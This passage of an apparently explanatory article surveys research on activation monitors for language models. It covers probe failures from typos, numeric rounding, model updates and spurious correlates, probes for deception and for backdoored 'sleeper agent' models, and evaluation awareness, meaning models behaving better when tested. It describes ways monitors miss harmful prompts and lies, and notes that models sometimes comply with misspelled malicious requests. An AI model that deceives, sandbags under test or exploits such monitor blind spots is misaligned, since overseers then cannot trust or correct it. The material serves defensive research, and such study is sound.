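A monitor can also read the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of the activation vector. The autoencoder computes its latents from that vector, so they contain no extra information, and they lose whatever the autoencoder fails to represent. They could still help when there are few labelled examples. If a harmful property depends on only a few latents, a classifier may find these more easily than it can fit a direction in thousands of dimensions.

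In 2024, Anthropic reported in its Transformer Circuits Thread that classifiers trained on latents could detect harmful prompts about biological weapons roughly as well as classifiers trained on activation vectors.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) then tested the idea on 113 datasets. They chose four conditions in which latents seemed most likely to help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. Latents did better on some datasets, but adding latent-based classifiers to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Latents also seemed useful for finding misleading cues and poor-quality datasets, but simpler methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers call these findings "substantially more negative" than those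 they published a few months earlier.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025. When they tried to detect harmful intent in prompts that differed from the training data, sparse autoencoder latents did worse than linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

This is fairly strong evidence against using current latents to detect a property that someone has already named and labelled, though not against using them for discovery.

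### Does a monitor need the original activations?

Activations might reveal information that text doesn't, such as a model's unstated reason for an answer. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested how much a monitor gains from the activations that produced the answer.

Researchers gave four open models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Each prompt included a hint about which answer the user favoured. The researchers kept the cases in which the model gave that answer, and trained monitors to predict whether it would have answered differently without the hint. They got the correct labels by also running the model without the hint.

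Each monitor was a small set of extra weights that switched on only after the conversation ended, so it read the model's stored activations without affecting the answer. For comparison, the researchers changed the conversation, ran the same model on the new version, and trained separate monitors on those activations. These monitors still had to predict what happened in the original run.

| What the prediction used | Detection score, range across the four models |
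|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96–0.98 |
| Same text in a different chat format | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same text with an added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrased text | 0.87–0.91 |
| The model's preference for its answer over the alternative | 0.92–0.96 |
| The model's own reply to the question, without training | 0.64–0.80 |

The original activations gave the best average score for every model, but they beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. For one model, the confidence intervals for the gains over both same-text versions included zero.

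The gain was often larger on the roughly 15% of test cases in which paraphrasing the post changed the correct label. All the methods did worse on these cases, and the model's preference for its answer, a strong predictor overall, scored up to 0.275 points lower on them than on the others. The original activations may therefore matter most when a model's behaviour depends on the exact wording, though Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to know why the activations help.

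Running the model again on the same text thus recovers nearly all of the useful information. This makes the compute that probes save by avoiding a second run a stronger argument for them than privileged access to the model's reasons. The result also suggests that Anthropic's probe and its separate classifiers may make different mistakes simply because they rely on different models reading the same text. But the study doesn't show that another language model would predict the behaviour equally well, because every altered version went through the guarded model itself. The model also chose between only two single-token answers, so the original activations could have a larger advantage on longer tasks.

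## Where activation monitors fail, and how much superposition explains, 2024 to 2026

Better ways of combining token scores fixed most of the Gemini probes' misses on long prompts, which suggests that superposition was not the main cause. The same reasoning helps diagnose most of the failures that researchers reported in 2026. If another linear probe works on the same activation vectors, overlapping features had not made the information unreadable.

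### Typing errors

If a user asks Llama 3.1 8B "What is the capital of Crance?", the model remarks that they probably meant France and answers Paris, but the typo still changes its activations considerably. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) replaced letters with their keyboard neighbours in 100 prompts and compared the activation vectors before and after. In three models, the vector at the misspelt token turned by 43 to 56 degrees on average, while its length barely changed. For comparison, the vectors at the ends of two different prompts were about 35 degrees apart in Llama. Within about ten tokens, the effect had fallen below 15% of its original size.

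A probe that reads a single token is vulnerable to a typo just before that token. David and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using about 168,000 prompts from 29 public datasets. The probe read one late layer of Llama at the last token of the user's message. They added one to five small errors to each test message, including a typo in the last word and wrong punctuation.

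| Probe, at a false-alarm rate of 1% | Malicious prompts caught, no added errors | Caught with added errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the last token of the message | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Same, but trained on messages with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reads a token about 30 tokens later | 99.3% | 98.7% |

For the last of these probes, the system adds a fixed piece of text after the message and reads the activations at the end of that text, where the effect of the typos has mostly faded. It discards the text before the model answers.

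The original probe's detection score fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so it barely showed the problem. A nonlinear classifier reading the same token lost as much as the linear one. Probes that combined all the tokens of a message lost at most half a percentage point.

Heavier errors were harder to repair. With a typo in every second word, the share of malicious prompts caught fell by 17 percentage points for a probe that weighted all tokens equally and by about 4 for an attention probe. The language models also sometimes refused a malicious request when it was spelled correctly but complied when it was misspelled this way.

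The simplest explanation is that the probe had not been trained on such errors and read the activations at a bad moment. Features related to misspelling may also overlap with the probe's direction, but David and colleagues did not test this.

In the same study, the probes failed much more badly on datasets left out of training than on prompts with typos. When the researchers left out one dataset and tested on it, the average detection score fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe's design. Seven of the left-out datasets contained both malicious and harmless prompts. On these, the single-token probe caught only 38.9% of the malicious prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and reading later raised this to 47.2%. For a monitor that will face new kinds of attack, these figures are probably more informative than the 97.4%.

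### Rounding errors

The same prompt can produce slightly different activations on different runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so a long sum depends on the order of its terms, and this order can change with the number of requests a server processes together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested whether this affects monitors by training 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then changing the numerical format and how many requests were processed together.

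When the probes read the prompt, only 0.076% of their verdicts changed. With 32-bit numbers, none of 201,960 verdicts changed when only the number of requests varied.

Geometry helps explain this. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the number of requests moved Llama's activation vectors by about 1.3% of their length. If such an error is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, it changes the reading along any one direction by only about 0.02% of the vector's length.

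While the models were writing, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mainly because the models wrote different text. A tiny rounding error can determine which of two almost equally likely tokens comes next. In bfloat16, changing the number of requests led to a different token at position 20 in a quarter of cases. Where the tokens had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with at most 0.15% where the tokens matched. The probes were therefore mostly responding to a real difference in their input, so these changes are not evidence of interference.

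This is reassuring, but the probes judged whether film reviews were positive and whether messages were spam, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to a safety filter with a very strict threshold. In another 16-bit format, however, Gemma 3 4B produced numbers too large for the format to represent, leaving a monitor with no usable activations in most of the layers tested.

### Monitors on an updated model

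Developers often compress a model or train it further after building a monitor for it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, then updated the models without changing the probes. The probes detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes requests, and requests that only look unsafe. Duan tested them at six depths in each model.

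| Update | Detection score fell by at least 0.05 | Detection score fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression, three kinds | 0.8–3.3% of tests | 0% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 43% | 14% |
| Fine-tuning a compressed model | 54% | 14% |

Across all updates, the probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for the probes for requests that only look unsafe. The choice of updates may explain part of this difference, since some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text.

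The property usually remained readable after the update. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the direction along which the models represented the property, while the old probes still read the old direction. Masip and colleagues described a form of forgetting that happens in the same way, when a model's later layers still read the old direction.

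Duan could also repair the old probes without any labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model and fitted a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, since recovering half the lost score counted as a repair. But the repaired probes for personal information scored between 0.853 and 0.861, about the same as the original 0.855.

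Retraining the probe worked too well for fine-tuning to have created interference that no linear probe could avoid. Fine-tuning may still have changed how much the features overlap, which Duan did not measure. An outdated probe keeps producing plausible scores, so the developer will not notice the failure without testing the probe again.

### How a probe learns the wrong property

A probe can also fail when the model is unchanged and the text is spelled normally, because the probe has learned something that only correlated with the intended property in its training data. This can happen without superposition.

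Suppose a model represents "this answer is true" with the direction (1, 0) and "this answer follows the instructions" with the direction (0, 1), and the second feature is twice as strong when present. In the probe's training data, every true answer follows its instructions and every false answer breaks them. True answers then have the activation vector (1, 2) and false ones (0, 0), so a difference-of-means probe has the direction (1, 2).

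The probe gives a score of 1 to a true answer that breaks its instructions, with vector (1, 0), and a score of 4 to a false answer that follows them, with vector (0, 2). It therefore rates the false answer as more truthful, even though there are only two features in two dimensions and they don't overlap.

Better training data solve this problem. If true and false answers each follow the instructions half the time, their average vectors are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the difference is (1, 0), the correct direction.

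### Probes for deception

Probes for deception are especially prone to this problem because researchers have to construct the examples. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset that counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The rule is sensible, but a probe trained on such examples might learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. The study therefore also tests its probes on other kinds of lie, such as claiming not to know something when the user has stated a harmful purpose.

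An early success had a similar limitation. In 2024, Anthropic reported probes for "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to misbehave, such as by writing insecure code, when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. To build a probe, the researchers compared activations for the answers "yes" and "no" to a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probes needed no examples of the trigger or the misbehaviour, yet their detection scores were above 0.99.

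The researchers found a single, very prominent direction in the models' representations that encoded whether a prompt would trigger the misbehaviour. Training a model to switch between two kinds of behaviour may itself create such a strong signal. If so, deception that developed unintentionally could be much harder to detect. According to a LessWrong post about the paper, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* claims that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

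Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) also trained probes on small, artificial datasets. In one, they instructed a model to be honest or dishonest about simple scientific facts. In another, the model played characters with a motive to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested these probes and several others on models playing people with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, each of which gave a true and a false answer to every question. At first, the false answers came with the instruction to play the character and the true ones with the usual instruction to be a helpful assistant. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instruction.

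To rule this out, the researchers placed both answers after the same instruction to play the character. They also built a test like the example above, in which the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it. These are the detection scores of some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Training data | Different instructions | Same instructions | True answer breaks the format |
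|---|---|---|---|
| Told to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| One yes-or-no pair, as for the sleeper agents | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True and false facts, some with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probes in the last two rows are both linear and read the same type of token. The main difference is that von Klinski and colleagues also trained the last one on examples in which the true answer disobeyed an order, and on one more topic. This raised the score on the formatting test from 0.105 to 1.000. The older probe's low score therefore came mainly from its training data, and overlapping features did not prevent a linear probe from detecting whether the answer was true.

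The researchers designed the new training data with such tests in mind, so the perfect score is less informative than the improvement on the characters. Other misleading correlates probably remain. On Gemma 4, a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for such correlates, but only 0.171 on characters with the same instructions.

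Some of the disagreement is about what should be labelled a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant. By this standard, a model that plays a flat-earther on request is lying. Someone else might call this acting and prefer a probe that doesn't flag it. Better measurements cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides want the monitor to detect different things.

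Even a probe with a high detection score may miss most deception at a realistic threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of a Gemini model carrying out tasks with tools. A probe for false statements had a detection score of 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive records when it flagged 1% of ordinary turns. It caught 56.8% when it flagged 2%.

The probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the records. It could therefore detect signs of deception in the text, but had no access to anything Gemini represented internally but did not write down.

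### Probes for evaluation awareness

A model that can tell when someone is testing it might behave better in tests than in ordinary use. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau looked for it in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or a test.

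They then tested whether the probes could separate real conversations from prompts in an honesty benchmark. Every model had at least one layer with a detection score above 0.7, though some layers scored below chance. Reporting the best layer somewhat overstates how well a monitor would perform if its layer had to be chosen in advance.

Benchmark prompts differ from real conversations in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues think these differences are unlikely to dominate, because their training pairs matched in all three. But the test prompts did not match, and any difference that changes the reading along the probe's direction can affect the score. Heidari and colleagues cite Devbunova (2026), who warns that a prompt's format can distort the readings of such probes. The label is also uncertain, because it records where a prompt came from, not whether the model represented it as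 a test.

The models' written answers are another possible check on the probe. Heidari and colleagues asked a language model to rate, from 0 to 3, how clearly each answer showed that the model that wrote it thought it was being tested. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0. The correlation between this rating and the probe's reading stayed below 0.19 for every model and layer, and for four of the six models it was no better than the correlation for a random direction.

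This is weaker evidence against the probes than it seems, because so few answers scored above 0. Even if a probe ranked all of those answers above the rest, the rank correlation would be only about 0.41 for the model that mentioned tests most often and 0.07 for the one that mentioned them least. A model could also represent a prompt as a test without mentioning it, which is why a developer would want to read its activations.

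The researchers also steered four of the models along the probe's direction. This raised the average rating by between 0.2 and 1.5 points in three of them, while the fourth gave irregular results and sometimes no answer. The direction can therefore affect what a model writes about tests. But the steering vectors were up to as long as a typical activation vector, and strengthening any concept can make a model mention it where it doesn't belong, so this experiment can't show that the models had recognised the benchmark prompts as tests.

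Heidari and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that discuss evaluation awareness in their own models, and note that the companies measure it in different ways. According to a 2026 Anthropic system card they cite (a safety report published with a model), an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. The evaluator based that decision on what the model wrote. Activations could add evidence about models that don't mention being tested.

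Developers can also change the activations and repeat the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet, where simple steering was more effective than more complex methods. If a model behaves worse when steering makes it treat a test as real, the original test probably made it look too safe. But steering may have caused some of the bad behaviour by disturbing other features, so developers can use the result as a warning but not as a measurement of how the model would behave in ordinary use.

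### How much of this is interference?

None of these studies measured how much of a monitor's error came from interference between overlapping features. They give fairly good evidence for other causes in particular cases, such as a misleading correlate in the formatting test and a shifted direction after fine-tuning.

The causes are much harder to separate when text is unlike the training data. New text can activate overlapping features that the probe never learned to avoid, so a failure that looks like a lack of suitable training data could also come from interference, or from both.

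The probe for malicious prompts shows why this is hard to settle. When its training data included all 29 datasets, a single direction worked very well on all of them. That suggests a general direction for malicious intent existed, and that training on fewer datasets failed to find it. But many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so the probe may have done well by learning to recognise the datasets instead of malicious intent.

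A better experiment would train the probe on balanced examples from many sources and keep adding more. Errors caused by a misleading correlate or missing data should shrink, while those caused by unavoidable interference should level off and be more common on inputs with many active features. The researchers could then check whether the remaining errors follow the overlaps between the probe's direction and the active features. This check requires knowing the features, and the audits of sparse autoencoders suggest that current lists of latents are not good enough.

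Superposition may cause more monitor failures than the published cases suggest, because researchers notice and explain the failures they can repair. A property that no linear probe can read would probably appear in the literature as an unexplained low score, or not at all.

### What a silent monitor shows

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are deceptive, and that a monitor flags 19% of the deceptive answers and 1% of the others. If the monitor does not flag an answer, the chance that the answer is deceptive falls only from 1% to about 0.8%. If the monitor instead flagged 90% of the deceptive answers, the chance would fall to about 0.1%. The absence of a flag can therefore be useful evidence, but only if the monitor rarely misses the kind of deception in question.

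Researchers can measure a monitor's miss rate only on cases they have labelled. The rate for a kind of deception nobody has thought of is unknown and could be close to 100%, because a probe for one kind of harmful plan may not respond to another.

A monitor built on latents may have no latent for the relevant concept, or the latent may fail to activate because a more specific one has absorbed it. Shi and colleagues also describe work by Bal (2026) on artificial data with known features, in which some latents pointed in almost exactly the right direction but never activated when their feature was present. A latent's direction is therefore not enough to show that it works as a detector.

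The model might also represent the property in a form that a linear probe can't read, or along a curve that takes several latents to capture. Or the information might be only in layers and tokens that the monitor doesn't read. Inputs or training can also shift activations in ways that make a monitor miss its target.

An alarm is easier to investigate than the absence of one, because someone can read the conversation that set it off, look for an innocent explanation and run further tests. When a monitor raises no alarm, there is no particular conversation to examine, and a random sample will rarely include a rare problem.

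### How far to rely on monitors

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes an ambitious case for interpretability in a 2025 essay. He argues that developers can put filters on a model, but that people can trick it in a huge number of ways, which can be discovered only by trial. He says that if people could look inside models, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. He adds that models are kept out of some financial and safety-critical uses, where even a few mistakes could be very harmful, because they are opaque.

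His argument is about what better tools might do. The monitors in use by 2026 read activations, but in practice they are still filters, and testers still find their weaknesses one at a time. Blocking every trick would require a guarantee that the monitor works on the worst combination of features as well as on ordinary text. Superposition is a serious obstacle to such a guarantee, because fixed linear probes can give one only in very wide layers.

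Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, doubts that current research, in interpretability or elsewhere, will produce highly reliable ways to monitor superintelligent systems. He argues that interpretability methods produce errors, that there is no ground truth to check their results against, and that it is hard to prove the absence of deception. A sufficiently intelligent system could also get around tests that measure only its behaviour. He recommends combining several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability.

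The failures described above suggest using several safeguards rather than relying on a single test, but adding safeguards helps only if they fail on different cases. Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful conversations will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same conversations. A probe and a separate language model might make fairly different mistakes, as Anthropic found with its classifiers, while two probes trained on the same artificial examples of lying would probably make many of the same mistakes.

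Nanda also supports a more practical case for probes. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he calls himself "a big convert to probes" and describes them as a simple, boring technique that works. His team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to understand models completely and now favours methods that researchers can check on current models, using tasks connected to specific safety goals.

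This case is strongest for named risks, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers can collect examples, agree on most of the labels and measure how often a probe is wrong. They can test it on text with typos and on new datasets, and retest it whenever they update the model. They can do all this without knowing every feature in the model or whether the probe's direction is the "true" one.

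The same case is much weaker for deception. A developer can train a probe that needs little compute on constructed lies, and its alarms may be worth investigating. But nobody has a large set of confirmed, unintended deceptions by capable models to test how many the probe misses.
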